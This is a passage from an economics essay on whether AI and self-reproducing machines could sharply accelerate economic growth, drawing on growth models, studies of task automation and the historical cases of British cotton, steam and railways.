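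In one worked example, a person's work yields at most two robots' worth of services, however much machinery supports it. If a robot does 60% as much work as a person, ten robots can produce up to twelve robots' worth of services, so the number of robots can grow. At 40%, they produce eight at most, and the industry can't replace what it uses. The threshold for self-sustaining growth is 50%, so robots can reach it while they are still much worse than people at the work.

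Below the threshold, robot makers can't do without people. Robots then become more expensive as wages rise, which removes much of the reason to automate. Above it, the price of robots relative to the cost of machinery has an upper limit. As the economy accumulates machinery, wages eventually rise above the cost of using robots, and firms automate more. Income per person then grows without limit if some households are patient enough to keep investing. Labour's share of income falls toward zero, although wages may keep rising.

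Ray and Mookherjee assume at first that robots could do every task at some cost. They then allow for consumer goods that always need human work, such as live music, and find that growth continues as long as the industries that make machinery, robots and education don't need people. Rebelo reached much the same conclusion. But human labour is the only input in their model that nobody can produce, so the model leaves out any limit on the supply of land or ore.

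### A reproducing sector inside an ordinary economy

A self-reproducing sector would start small, alongside industries that still use workers. Trammell and Korinek analyse two versions of this situation that lead to very different growth rates.

In one model, a sector that uses only robots and an ordinary sector that uses workers and equipment make the same goods. Investors put their capital wherever an extra unit earns most. An extra unit in the robot sector always earns A. In the example economy with 100 machines and output of 50, an extra machine in the ordinary sector adds about 0.17 a year, so a robot sector with an A of 0.15 would attract no capital, even if its robots could build more robots.

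With an A of 0.5, capital leaves the ordinary sector until the return there also reaches 0.5, which happens when 19 of the 100 machines remain. Total output rises from 50 to 69, but the workers have much less equipment, so their combined pay falls from 33 to 19. All additional capital then goes into robots, and the growth rate of the whole economy settles toward 15%. A robot sector can therefore be technically possible for a long time without appearing in economic statistics, then expand quickly after a modest improvement.

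The robots may not have to improve. In a related model, Trammell and Korinek show that robots become worth building once wages have risen far enough, even if the robots' cost doesn't change. They conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely at some point if machines able to do all work can be built at any cost, though we can't tell from this argument when it would happen.

In the other version, machines can reproduce themselves but consumer goods still need labour. Trammell and Korinek use a formula in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in consumer goods is 1, so consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital, where α is capital's share of income in the consumer goods sector. If α is one third and capital grows at 15% a year, consumption grows at about 5%. (Their printed formula would give 8.3% because it leaves out depreciation.) After ten years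 of 15% capital growth and 5% consumption growth, the economy has four times as many machines but only about 60% more consumption.

Growth of 5% would still be a growth transition for a country used to 2%. But the result holds only if the elasticity is exactly 1, which Trammell and Korinek call an edge case. If capital and labour are complements in consumer goods, consumption grows only as fast as technology raises workers' productivity, however many machines there are. If they are substitutes, consumption growth gradually approaches the growth rate of capital.

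In Rebelo's model, which has the same structure, capital goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods at a rate equal to the gap between their growth rates, or about 10% a year in the example. Investment's share of total output therefore stays constant, even though its volume grows three times as fast as consumption. A sector can thus reproduce itself at 15% a year indefinitely without becoming a larger part of GDP.

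### Fixed resources

The analysis so far has left out the land, energy and minerals that real reproducing machines would need, which are limited in supply. Trammell and Korinek add a limited resource by assuming that capital and labour together earn a share ᾱ of income and the resource earns the rest.

In this model, A stands for the general level of technology rather than the output of one machine, and g_A is its growth rate. In the long run the number of machines grows as fast as output, at a rate g. The machines contribute ᾱg to growth, technology contributes g_A, and the fixed resource contributes nothing. So g = g_A + ᾱg, which rearranges to

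g = g_A/(1 − ᾱ)

Suppose technology improves by 1% a year. In an ordinary economy with fixed labour, where machines earn one third of income, output grows at 1.5% a year. If machines can do all the work and resources earn 5% of income, ᾱ is 0.95 and output grows at 20%. Growth falls to 10% if resources earn 10% of income, and to 5% if they earn 20%.

A 5% resource share slows growth only gradually because output depends so little on resources. Doubling the number of machines on the same land raises output by 93% instead of 100%. Even without technological progress, growth would take a very long time to stop. In the earlier example, capital that starts growing at 15% would still be growing at almost 10% after a hundredfold increase, and would stop growing only after increasing about 90-million-fold.

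This assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between machines and resources, so that resources always earn the same share of income. If the two are complements, resources become the bottleneck and their share keeps rising. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same starting point, capital stops growing after a 31-fold increase and output after a 12-fold increase. By then, resource owners receive more than 60% of all income. The increase in output would be huge, but growth would continue only if better technology made the same resources more productive.

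Trammell and Korinek think a hard limit of this kind is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. They cite estimates that natural resources earn less than 5% of income, a share that isn't rising appreciably, and that sunlight delivers energy to the earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The sunlight figure is good evidence that the ultimate limit is far away. The 5% share is weaker evidence, because it comes from an economy in which labour is scarce. It doesn't show how expensive land or power would become if labour were no longer scarce and the number of machines doubled every five years.

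### Saving and Hanson's fast mode

The example keeps the saving rate at one half, but how much people save depends on what they can earn. This dependence is central to the economist Robin Hanson's explanation of rapid growth in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), in which the world economy has a slow mode and a fast mode.

In the slow mode, the return on investment depends on how much people require in order to save. They want about 3% a year because they are impatient, plus about 2% because they expect to be richer later and will value extra money less. When technology creates more good projects, people save more, and the return hardly changes. In the fast mode, they already save about as much as they can, so the world's wealth limits investment. Better projects can then raise the return sharply, and growth rises with it.

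The change from one mode to the other is abrupt. Hanson estimated that in 1995 the world devoted 34% of its capital, including human skills, to making more capital. If investors receive half of the benefits their projects create, as he assumed, that share is consistent with a total return of 10% and consumption growth of 2% per person. In his equations, a share of 45% corresponds to a return of 32% and growth of about 13%, and both rise without limit as the share approaches 50%.

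Hanson doubted that a single technology could bring about this change quickly. A technology that made a moderate number of projects much more profitable might not affect growth at all, because investors would race to start those projects earlier and use up the extra profit. To raise growth, a technology has to raise the return on the worst project that anyone still undertakes, so it has to improve almost every kind of capital. In his example, producing electricity for almost nothing would have only a minor effect at first, because consumers pay mostly for transporting it.

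A robot sector like Trammell and Korinek's would meet Hanson's condition without improving every other kind of capital. It can absorb any amount of investment at the same return, so nobody would accept a lower return elsewhere. But this holds only while the sector is self-reproducing. If it depends on some fixed input, its return falls as investment increases, and Hanson's objection applies again.

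Hanson also projected that the economy would enter the fast mode around 2150 if past trends in saving continued. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that the projection rested on only three usable data points and that people might have saved more because life had become less risky. Hanson didn't dispute that his extrapolation was problematic, so the date deserves little weight.

### Improvement on top of reproduction

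In the self-reproducing economy, the growth rate sA − d is constant as long as A is, so reproduction alone gives steady exponential growth. If each machine also becomes more productive, A rises, which raises the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double their numbers in one year and triple them in the next. The table shows a milder case, where A starts at 0.5 and rises by 2% a year. All three economies save half of their output and lose 10% of their machines each year.

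| Year | Fixed labour: machines (growth) | Self-reproducing, constant A: machines (growth) | Self-reproducing, A rising 2% a year: machines (growth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (15%) | 100 (15%) | 100 (15%) |
| 10 | 230 (4.4%) | 405 (15%) | 496 (20.5%) |
| 20 | 308 (1.8%) | 1,637 (15%) | 4,045 (27.1%) |

With A improving at only 2% a year, growth passes 30% after 24 years. A fall in saving could slow this acceleration, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Trammell and Korinek show that under standard assumptions about preferences, saving would not fall fast enough to prevent it. But the acceleration is self-sustaining only if the sector itself produces the improvement in A. If the 2% comes from human researchers elsewhere, growth stops accelerating when they stop making progress.

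Hanson's later paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) models an economy with machines that can do any human job, and shows how much growth can depend on technological improvement. It assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that general technology improves by 1% a year. Once the machines are cheap enough to use, growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to 45%, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

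Almost all of that increase comes from the falling price of computers. If computer prices are held constant in Hanson's formula, growth with intelligent machines is again about 4.3%. Reproduction adds so little because he deliberately assumed diminishing returns to all inputs, so that doubling every input raises output by only about 70%. Jobs that only people can do also slow growth, much as a fixed resource does. If 5% of output goes to people in such jobs, the doubling time lengthens from 18 months to 27.

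Hanson then let technology improve with experience, so that producing more machines made them better and cheaper. This made the results extremely sensitive to labour's share of output. Lowering that share from 25% to 24.1% shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 24%, growth never settled at a steady rate and kept accelerating. Because a difference of one percentage point changes the results this much, the model can show that acceleration is possible but can't predict whether or when it will happen.

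Erdil and Besiroglu derive a more general condition for when investment also pays for research and AI can do both research and production. Whether growth accelerates then depends on how much output rises when capital doubles and on the returns to research, meaning how much research effort adds to progress relative to how fast further progress gets harder. Using an estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research across the US economy, they find that growth accelerates without limit if doubling capital raises output by more than about 60%. A fixed resource that earns 5% of income would not prevent this, because doubling capital would still raise output by 93%. In Trammell and Korinek's version with the same resource, growth settles at 20% a year because technology there improves by 1% a year however large the economy becomes.

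## Whether one sector's growth spreads to the rest of the economy

The fourth premise of the argument is that the sector's gains reach the rest of the economy. A sector can grow entirely by reinvesting its own output and still change little outside it. Whether the gains spread depends largely on how people and firms respond when the sector's products become cheap.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol compared industries where productivity rises quickly with industries where it can hardly rise at all. A string quartet needs the same four players and the same half hour to perform a piece as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now makes many times more goods. Musicians' pay has to keep up with factory pay, or too few people would become musicians, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost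 disease. If people want concerts almost as much as before, they spend a growing share of their money on them, and manufacturing, the faster-improving industry, becomes a smaller share of the economy. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, apply this idea to AI and suggest that essential but hard-to-improve work may limit growth more than anything the economy does well.

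The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), in this case between the fast sector's product and everything else. Let Y_a be the output of the fast sector and Y_n the output of the rest. In competitive markets, the price of the sector's product relative to other prices is proportional to (Y_a/Y_n)^(−1/σ). Multiplying this by the ratio of the two volumes gives the ratio of the two sectors' values, which is therefore proportional to

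(Y_a/Y_n)^((σ−1)/σ)

If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so the sector's weight falls as the sector grows. If σ is above 1, its weight rises.

Suppose the sector starts with 5% of output and grows tenfold while the rest stands still. If σ is 0.5, the relative price of its product falls by 99%, so ten times the volume is worth a tenth as much, and the sector's share drops to about 0.5%. If σ is 1, the price falls by 90% and the share stays at 5%. If σ is 2, the price falls by only 68% and the share rises to 14%. With both volumes set to 1 at the start, total output is

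Y = [0.05 × Y_a^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.95 × Y_n^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The table gives the rise in total output, with the sector's share afterwards in brackets.

| Growth of the sector | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.7% (0.5%) | 12% (5%) | 23% (14%) |
| 100-fold | 5.2% (0.05%) | 26% (5%) | 110% (34%) |
| 1,000-fold | 5.3% (0.005%) | 41% (5%) | 541% (62%) |
| Without limit | 5.3% | no limit | no limit |

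If prices stayed fixed, the first tenfold increase would raise total output by 45%. Falling prices remove much of that gain, even when σ is 2.

The gap between the columns widens as the sector keeps growing. The second tenfold increase adds less than half a per cent to total output when σ is 0.5, but 71% when σ is 2. A sector that grows at a steady rate therefore gives a boost to economic growth that shrinks over time if σ is below 1, stays constant if σ is 1, and increases if σ is above 1. If the rest of the economy does not grow, only the last two cases could produce a growth transition.

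The example also assumes that everyone stays in their current job. If the sector employed 5% of workers and all of them eventually moved to the rest of the economy, the gain would still be one-time, but its limit with σ at 0.5 would be about 11% instead of 5.3%.

### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

Economists can ignore σ when improvements are small. Charles Hulten proved in 1978 that a small productivity gain in one industry raises the whole economy's productivity by the gain times the ratio of the industry's sales to GDP. The ratio uses sales rather than value added because a more productive baker also gets more bread out of each bag of flour.

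In the example, the sector buys nothing from the rest of the economy, so its weight is 5%. If its productivity rises by 10%, the theorem gives a gain of 0.5%, and the exact gain is between 0.46% and 0.49% for all three values of σ. For a tenfold rise, applying the same 5% weight throughout gives a gain of 12% whatever σ is. That is correct when σ is 1, but it is more than twice the true gain when σ is 0.5 and about half of it when σ is 2, because the weight changes as the sector's productivity rises.

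The economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to estimate that AI would raise US productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses the same method, and in one of its scenarios, inputs that sound fairly large produce a similarly small gain. Human work earns 60% of income in this scenario. By 2030, AI can help with or take over 20% of that work, firms use it in 20% of the cases where they could, and it cuts the cost of each case by 0.3 in logarithms, or about 26%. Multiplying 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%.

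Acemoglu's critics mostly dispute his inputs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his estimate. Each factor he multiplies is uncertain, so a few moderately more optimistic choices are enough to produce a gap of that size.

Replacing the theorem with an exact calculation would not by itself raise the estimate. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, the inputs are 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the theorem gives a productivity gain of about 15%. Their full solution gives a lower figure, 13.4%, because they set σ at 0.5. The theorem's more serious limitations are that it measures only productivity, which leaves out the extra output from the equipment firms buy to use AI, and that it takes as given the range of work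 AI can do.

### Jones and Tonetti on weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls the slow tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Making most of the links infinitely strong may hardly help. If σ between tasks is below 1 and machines do without limit all the tasks that earn a share s of income, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. Unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% with σ at 0.5 and by 0.9% with σ at 0.3, the value Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti prefer. They estimate that all the cognitive work AI might do accounts for a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of that work would raise GDP by about 19% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5, and would more than triple it with σ at 0.75.

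| Share of income from tasks that machines do without limit | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.5 | Output multiplied by, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.7 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 100 | 7.2 |

Most of the gain from automation comes from automating the last tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by 5%, while going from 90% to 95% doubles it. Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

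Jones and Tonetti build this idea into a model of automation. Production requires a fixed range of tasks, each of which people or machines can do, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks of several industries and judge how far firms had automated each one in each decade. The estimated share of tasks automated in American private business rose from about a third in 1950 to about four fifths in 2023.

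They then calculated that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If firms had kept using machines only for the tasks they had automated by 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later productivity growth. Growth continued because firms kept giving machines new tasks. Improving machines at the same tasks would soon have brought diminishing returns, as with the fast sector in the example with σ at 0.5.

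Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and their result is sensitive to it. If firms automated tasks half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their choice of σ has better support. For the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, they cite an estimate of about 0.3 from an analysis of many earlier studies, and more recent estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat those figures as upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate.

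In their projections, the economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines and so leads to more automation and more output. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business generally, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at the old growth rate. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In slides for a talk in May 2026, Jones showed a later version of this faster case, in which growth reaches 13%. Income in the faster case becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

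A single number, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ, measures the strength of the feedback. Growth accelerates without limit if Φ is above 1. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + x/(1 − σ)) / growth of output

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year. With people improving at 0.5% a year, output growing at 3% and x at 1.7%, Φ is close to 1. The more exact value for the slower case is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but only after a very long time. In the faster case, x is about 4% and Φ is about 2. Even then, the explosion takes about 40 years, because weak links hold it back until firms have automated nearly all of them.

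The model also shows that present growth figures are a poor guide to the distant future. In the slower case, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do them all, people always do 3% of them, or the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it. The first leads to explosive growth and the second to growth of about 0.5% a year, but all three paths look the same for the next 75 years.

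In the faster case, every industry improves at the computer industry's rate from the start, so the case does not describe growth spreading from one sector to the others. The real computer industry's growth did not spread in that way. By Jones and Tonetti's figures, its productivity grew by 12.8% a year from 1987 to 2017, while the average for private business since 1950 was 1.2%.

### Whether the slow tasks stay slow

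The weak-links argument loses its force if machines take over the slow tasks quickly. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks could be enough for explosive growth. That calculation assumes there are no bottlenecks, though they accept that bottlenecks matter. With bottlenecks, adding more AI workers to the same tasks helps less and less, but they find that growth can still be explosive if AI keeps moving into new tasks fast enough.

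Jones and Tonetti's formula helps quantify "fast enough". Once machines are so plentiful that only human tasks limit output, automating a share x of the remaining human tasks each year raises growth by about x/(1 − σ), partly because displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. With σ at 0.3, firms would have to automate about 17% of the remaining human tasks every year for growth to reach 30% a year. The rate in private business since 1950 has been just under 2%, and even the computer industry averaged only about 4%.

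Peter McCluskey, the investment writer who projected the growth of the chip industry, expects a break with that history. In Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), he predicts that robots will be able to do general labour as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and that the economy will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2040. He thinks his earlier date for such robots explains nearly all of his disagreement with Jones. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep caring for confused elderly patients and rewiring old buildings for at least several decades, whereas McCluskey expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

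McCluskey's main evidence is that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which the research organisation METR measures, is increasing rapidly. Those tasks are done on a computer, and his claim that the trend carries over to physical work is the weakest step in his argument. He supports this claim with recent demonstrations of robot dexterity, and argues that robots now mostly need more training data, more computing and ordinary hardware engineering. If he is right, Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of automation is a poor guide to the rate in the 2030s.

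McCluskey also claims that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer one of the weak links, but this goes too far. He expects limits such as energy to remain after 2030, and how much they slow growth would depend on σ between machines and energy.

Another objection is that firms have the most to gain from improving whatever holds them back. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a new idea in Jones and Tonetti's model improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, so nobody can aim research at the bottlenecks. He also suggests that AI could make people faster at bottleneck tasks, not only replace them. In the model, better machines never directly make people better at the tasks they still do.

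Both suggestions would speed up growth, but Coey doesn't estimate by how much, and he acknowledges that proposing extensions is much easier than building them. Firms have always had a reason to reduce their bottlenecks, so the historical rate of automation already reflects some of that effort. He proposes adding "digital workers", whose number grows with investment. Machines in the model can already replace people completely at any task they are good enough to do, so digital workers would matter only if they could do the tasks that machines cannot.

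### Whether spending moves toward what is cheap

A fast-growing sector could also become important without automating anything else, if people bought so much more of its product that its share of spending rose. For example, they might watch films made by AI instead of going to concerts. This is the case where σ is above 1, and its effects can be seen in economic data.

Nordhaus (2021) looked for such traces in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*. He defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply. Nordhaus wrote in the abstract of the 2015 version that the key question is how easily information can substitute for conventional inputs. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes one of his simulations, in which the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity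 of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25. Growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation doesn't change, because capital receives a growing share of income.

Nordhaus derived six predictions from this kind of model and compared them with the data. In the earlier version, the best estimates for four of the six had the opposite sign from the one predicted. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online summary, describes two of the tests. As a singularity approaches, productivity growth should speed up, but it had been slowing. Capital's share of income should also rise toward 100%. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was unlikely before 2100.

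Later data from Jones and Tonetti are mixed. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, which fits the singularity model. At that pace, the share would reach 100% in about another 150 years. But the share earned by computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s, has since fallen to 3.0% despite an enormous increase in computing power. The share formula predicts such a fall when σ is below 1.

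AI services have so far behaved more like a substitute. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on running AI models has grown 2.4-fold a year and volume 39-fold, which would imply a σ of about 1.3 if the share formula applied exactly. But those spending figures are modelled, and a new product usually gains share while people are discovering it, whatever its σ. Computers also gained share for several years before they began to lose it.

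### What a 32% gain by 2030 would require

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios show what has to happen for AI to have a large effect within a few years, but the economists don't assign probabilities to them. In the scenarios, AI takes over or assists only cognitive work, such as management, sales and office jobs, and σ between tasks is 0.5. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of all work, weighted by pay, and that people used it for about 10% of that work, so AI was involved in roughly 1.4% of all work. The table shows the three scenarios at the start of 2030.

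| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which firms use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work actually done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain in those cases | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
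| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the amount of work done with AI increases about 21-fold in three and a half years. AI creates no new tasks for people in cognitive jobs, whereas in the modest scenario one new task appears for every two that firms automate. Cognitive workers' wages end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and wages in other occupations end up 34% higher. Wages in those other occupations rise because work that AI can't do becomes scarce and expensive, which is an unusually fast case of Baumol's cost disease.

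The productivity gain of 13.4% accounts for less than half of the rise in GDP. Much of the rest comes from a capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. In the model, capital is worth 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth almost two years of American output. Investors would have to accumulate nearly all of it between mid-2026 and 2030, which means investing more than half of GDP a year on top of ordinary investment. Total private fixed investment in the United States, including housing, is currently less than a fifth of GDP. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital responds strongly because investors around the world can finance computing and firms can build it in a year or two. They do not model the saving needed to fund this investment, which may be harder to achieve than the 21-fold increase in use.

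Even growth of 15.4% would not necessarily be a growth transition. In the model, AI can never affect more than the 62% of work done in cognitive jobs. Once firms use it for all of that work, the tasks that people still do limit the gains from further improvements, so AI raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. A lasting increase in growth would have to come from new ideas, whose annual growth rises only from 1.67% to 2.02% in the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues think this is probably a lower bound, because they leave out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. They also leave out rapid progress in robots, which could extend the gains to physical work.

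### Whether GDP misses the gains

*AI will not supercharge GDP growth*, an opinion article in the Gulf Times, argues instead that AI may greatly improve people's lives with little of the improvement showing up in GDP, because powerful technologies make their products almost free. In its example, a drug in 2070 gives everyone a century of perfect health but counts for almost nothing in GDP because automated factories make it with cheap fusion power. The article also cites the economist Martin Feldstein, who observed in 2017 that smartphones had transformed communication while the telecoms sector's share of GDP had hardly changed.

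Real GDP corrects for falling prices, so a sector's small share of GDP doesn't prove that GDP understates the gain from its growth. In the tenfold example with σ at 0.5, the sector's share falls from 5% to 0.5%, but statisticians who measured prices accurately and updated their weights often would still record the full 4.7% rise in output. The gain is small because people place little value on more of something they already have in abundance.

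GDP does miss other benefits, including much of the value of free AI tools. If a new drug is cheap from the start, statisticians have no earlier, higher price to compare it with, so they may count only the small amount people spend on it. Korinek and colleagues note that GDP also largely excludes AI's help with unpaid work at home. Better health would still raise GDP indirectly if people worked more or for longer, but GDP would miss most of its value to them.

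The Gulf Times article also argues that AI is often used in contests where one side's gain is the other's loss. If two opposing law firms both use AI to search every precedent, neither gains a lasting advantage, and their clients may be no better off. The same applies to competing advertisers. GDP would correctly show no gain in these cases, because there is no extra output. Some of the productivity gains found in trials of individual workers would therefore shrink or disappear once everyone had the same tools.

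Unrecorded benefits contribute little to a growth transition, though they may be a good reason to value AI. A household that would have paid $1,000 a year for an AI assistant it gets for free is better off, but the developer doesn't receive that $1,000 to spend on data centres. Free services could speed up growth if they helped people produce more of whatever is scarce, and that extra production would appear in GDP.

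## Whether one sector drove past growth accelerations

The British Industrial Revolution is the best-documented growth transition, and people often cite its cotton mills and steam engines as proof that one small sector can transform an economy. The closest recent parallel is the American information technology boom after 1995. For both, economists have estimated how large the sector was at the start, how fast it grew, what sustained that growth and how far its gains spread.

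### Cotton and steam in Britain

Cotton started as a small part of British industry. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, cites an early estimate that cotton made up just under 2% of British industrial output in 1783, compared with 23% for iron. The estimate leaves out building, food and drink, so cotton's true share was even lower.

Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output grew about 23-fold, or a little over 7% a year. Most other industries grew by 40% to 200% over the whole 45 years. New spinning machines made cotton very profitable. This drew in more firms, whose competition quickly pushed down the price of cloth, and cotton then sold widely for clothes and furnishings. The profits could pay for new mills, but the industry was not self-reproducing, because it depended on raw cotton from overseas and a growing number of workers.

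Around 1980, Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley independently overturned economists' view that the whole British economy surged after 1800, as Harley recalls in *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (2019). *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021) compares older estimates by Charles Feinstein with the latest ones.

| Period | GDP growth, older estimate | GDP growth, latest estimate | Productivity growth (TFP), older estimate | Productivity growth (TFP), latest estimate |
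|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1800–1830 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 1830–1860 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Output per worker grew by only 0.2% to 0.3% a year until 1830, and then by 1.1%. Better price data and a smaller weight for cotton account for most of the downward revision in growth estimates. Suppose cotton grows by 7% a year and other industries by 1.5%. If cotton makes up 20% of industry, industrial output grows by 2.6%, but if it makes up 5%, output grows by 1.8%. Falling prices made the error in cotton's weight worse. Harley found that in 1841 cotton made up about three quarters of an older index of textile output but only about 40% of the value added in textiles. By his own figures, industry grew about a third more slowly than in earlier estimates.

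Later research found that Britain was already more industrial in the mid-18th century than Crafts and Harley had assumed. Crafts re-examined the evidence and raised his estimate of industrial productivity growth, but found that their picture of the whole economy still basically held. One remaining weakness is that the productivity figures depend on the assumption that capital's share of income was constant. Letting the share vary gives faster productivity growth.

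Crafts and Woltjer report that, even with a smaller weight, cotton accounted for 26% of productivity growth in the whole economy from 1780 to 1860. Cotton's own productivity grew by 1.9% a year. But productivity in the whole economy grew by only about 0.5% a year, so cotton contributed about 0.13 percentage points. A wider group of modernised industries, with 29% of the economy's output, accounted for 65% of productivity growth.

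Steam power spread more slowly than cotton. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that Britain had only 35,000 steam horsepower in 1800. By 1830 it had 160,000, as much as it got from water wheels, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a lot of coal. High-pressure engines eventually used over 90% less coal per horsepower than engines before Watt's, but textile mills could not use them economically until the 1840s.

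Crafts calculated steam's contribution to labour productivity growth by multiplying the growth in horsepower per worker by steam engines' share of national income, then adding the savings from cheaper power. From 1870 to 1910, for example, the cost of using one horsepower for a year fell from about £7.90 to £4.00 at constant prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use, that saved £38 million, or 1.8% of GDP. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

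By this method, steam added 0.01 points a year before 1800 and 0.02 points a year from 1800 to 1830. Steam did not drive the rise of cotton either, because inventors originally developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power.

### Leading sectors and railways

Walt Rostow, an American economic historian, argued in 1960 that industrialisation begins with a "take-off", a few decades in which one or more leading sectors grow very fast and start lasting growth in the rest of the economy. His main examples were cotton in Britain and railways in the United States. Leading sectors buy from other industries and supply them with cheaper goods or transport, so their effects can be much larger than their own output.

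The revised British figures don't show the sudden acceleration that Rostow called a take-off, and Crafts and Woltjer consider that description inappropriate. But a leading sector could still have caused a gradual acceleration, so its effects on other industries have to be measured separately.

In 1964, Robert Fogel calculated the "social saving" of American railways, meaning the extra cost of moving the same goods in 1890 by water and wagon instead of by rail. He put it at less than 5% of national product, equal to a year or two of ordinary growth. On this estimate, the American economy would have grown almost as large without railways.

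Fogel's method could miss larger effects because it doesn't count industries that would have developed differently without railways. Crafts considers this problem for Britain, where earlier studies found that railways had little influence on where industry settled before 1850. Canals had already made large industrial centres possible in Manchester and Birmingham. Crafts thinks steam's indirect effects may have mattered more later, when better engines and steamships encouraged larger factories and more trade.

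Railways are also the clearest historical case of a sector that grew very fast while small and then slowed. The table gives Crafts' estimates for Britain.

| | 1830–50 | 1850–70 | 1870–1910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of railway capital per worker | 22.8% | 5.9% | 0.4% |
| Railways' output compared with GDP | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Railways' contribution to annual productivity growth | 0.16 points | 0.26 points | 0.07 points |
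| Contribution of other steam engines | 0.04 points | 0.12 points (1850–70) | 0.14 points |

By 1855, the capital invested in railways equaled 30% of GDP. The main lines were already in place, and there was less and less reason to build more. Steam's total contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent. It then fell, mainly because railway construction had slowed. Railways did not meet the second of the four premises, that a sector keeps growing fast as it becomes large.

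Faster growth in the United States in the early 20th century also came from many sectors. Crafts and Woltjer report productivity growth of 1.3% a year from 1899 to 1941, more than twice the British rate during the Industrial Revolution. Productivity grew fastest in electric utilities, at 5% a year, but the industry accounted for only 5% of total productivity growth. Allowing for the redesign of factories around electric motors raises electricity's contribution in the 1920s from 0.14 to 0.37 percentage points a year, still a modest part of American growth.

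### How Britain escaped the limits of its land

Before the Industrial Revolution, land limited the production of almost everything, because it supplied food for people, feed for working animals and wood for fuel. Adding workers to the same fields raised output, but each extra worker added less than the one before. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used this relationship to estimate productivity in England from 1250 to 1870.

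Their simplest model makes wages depend on productivity and on the amount of land per worker:

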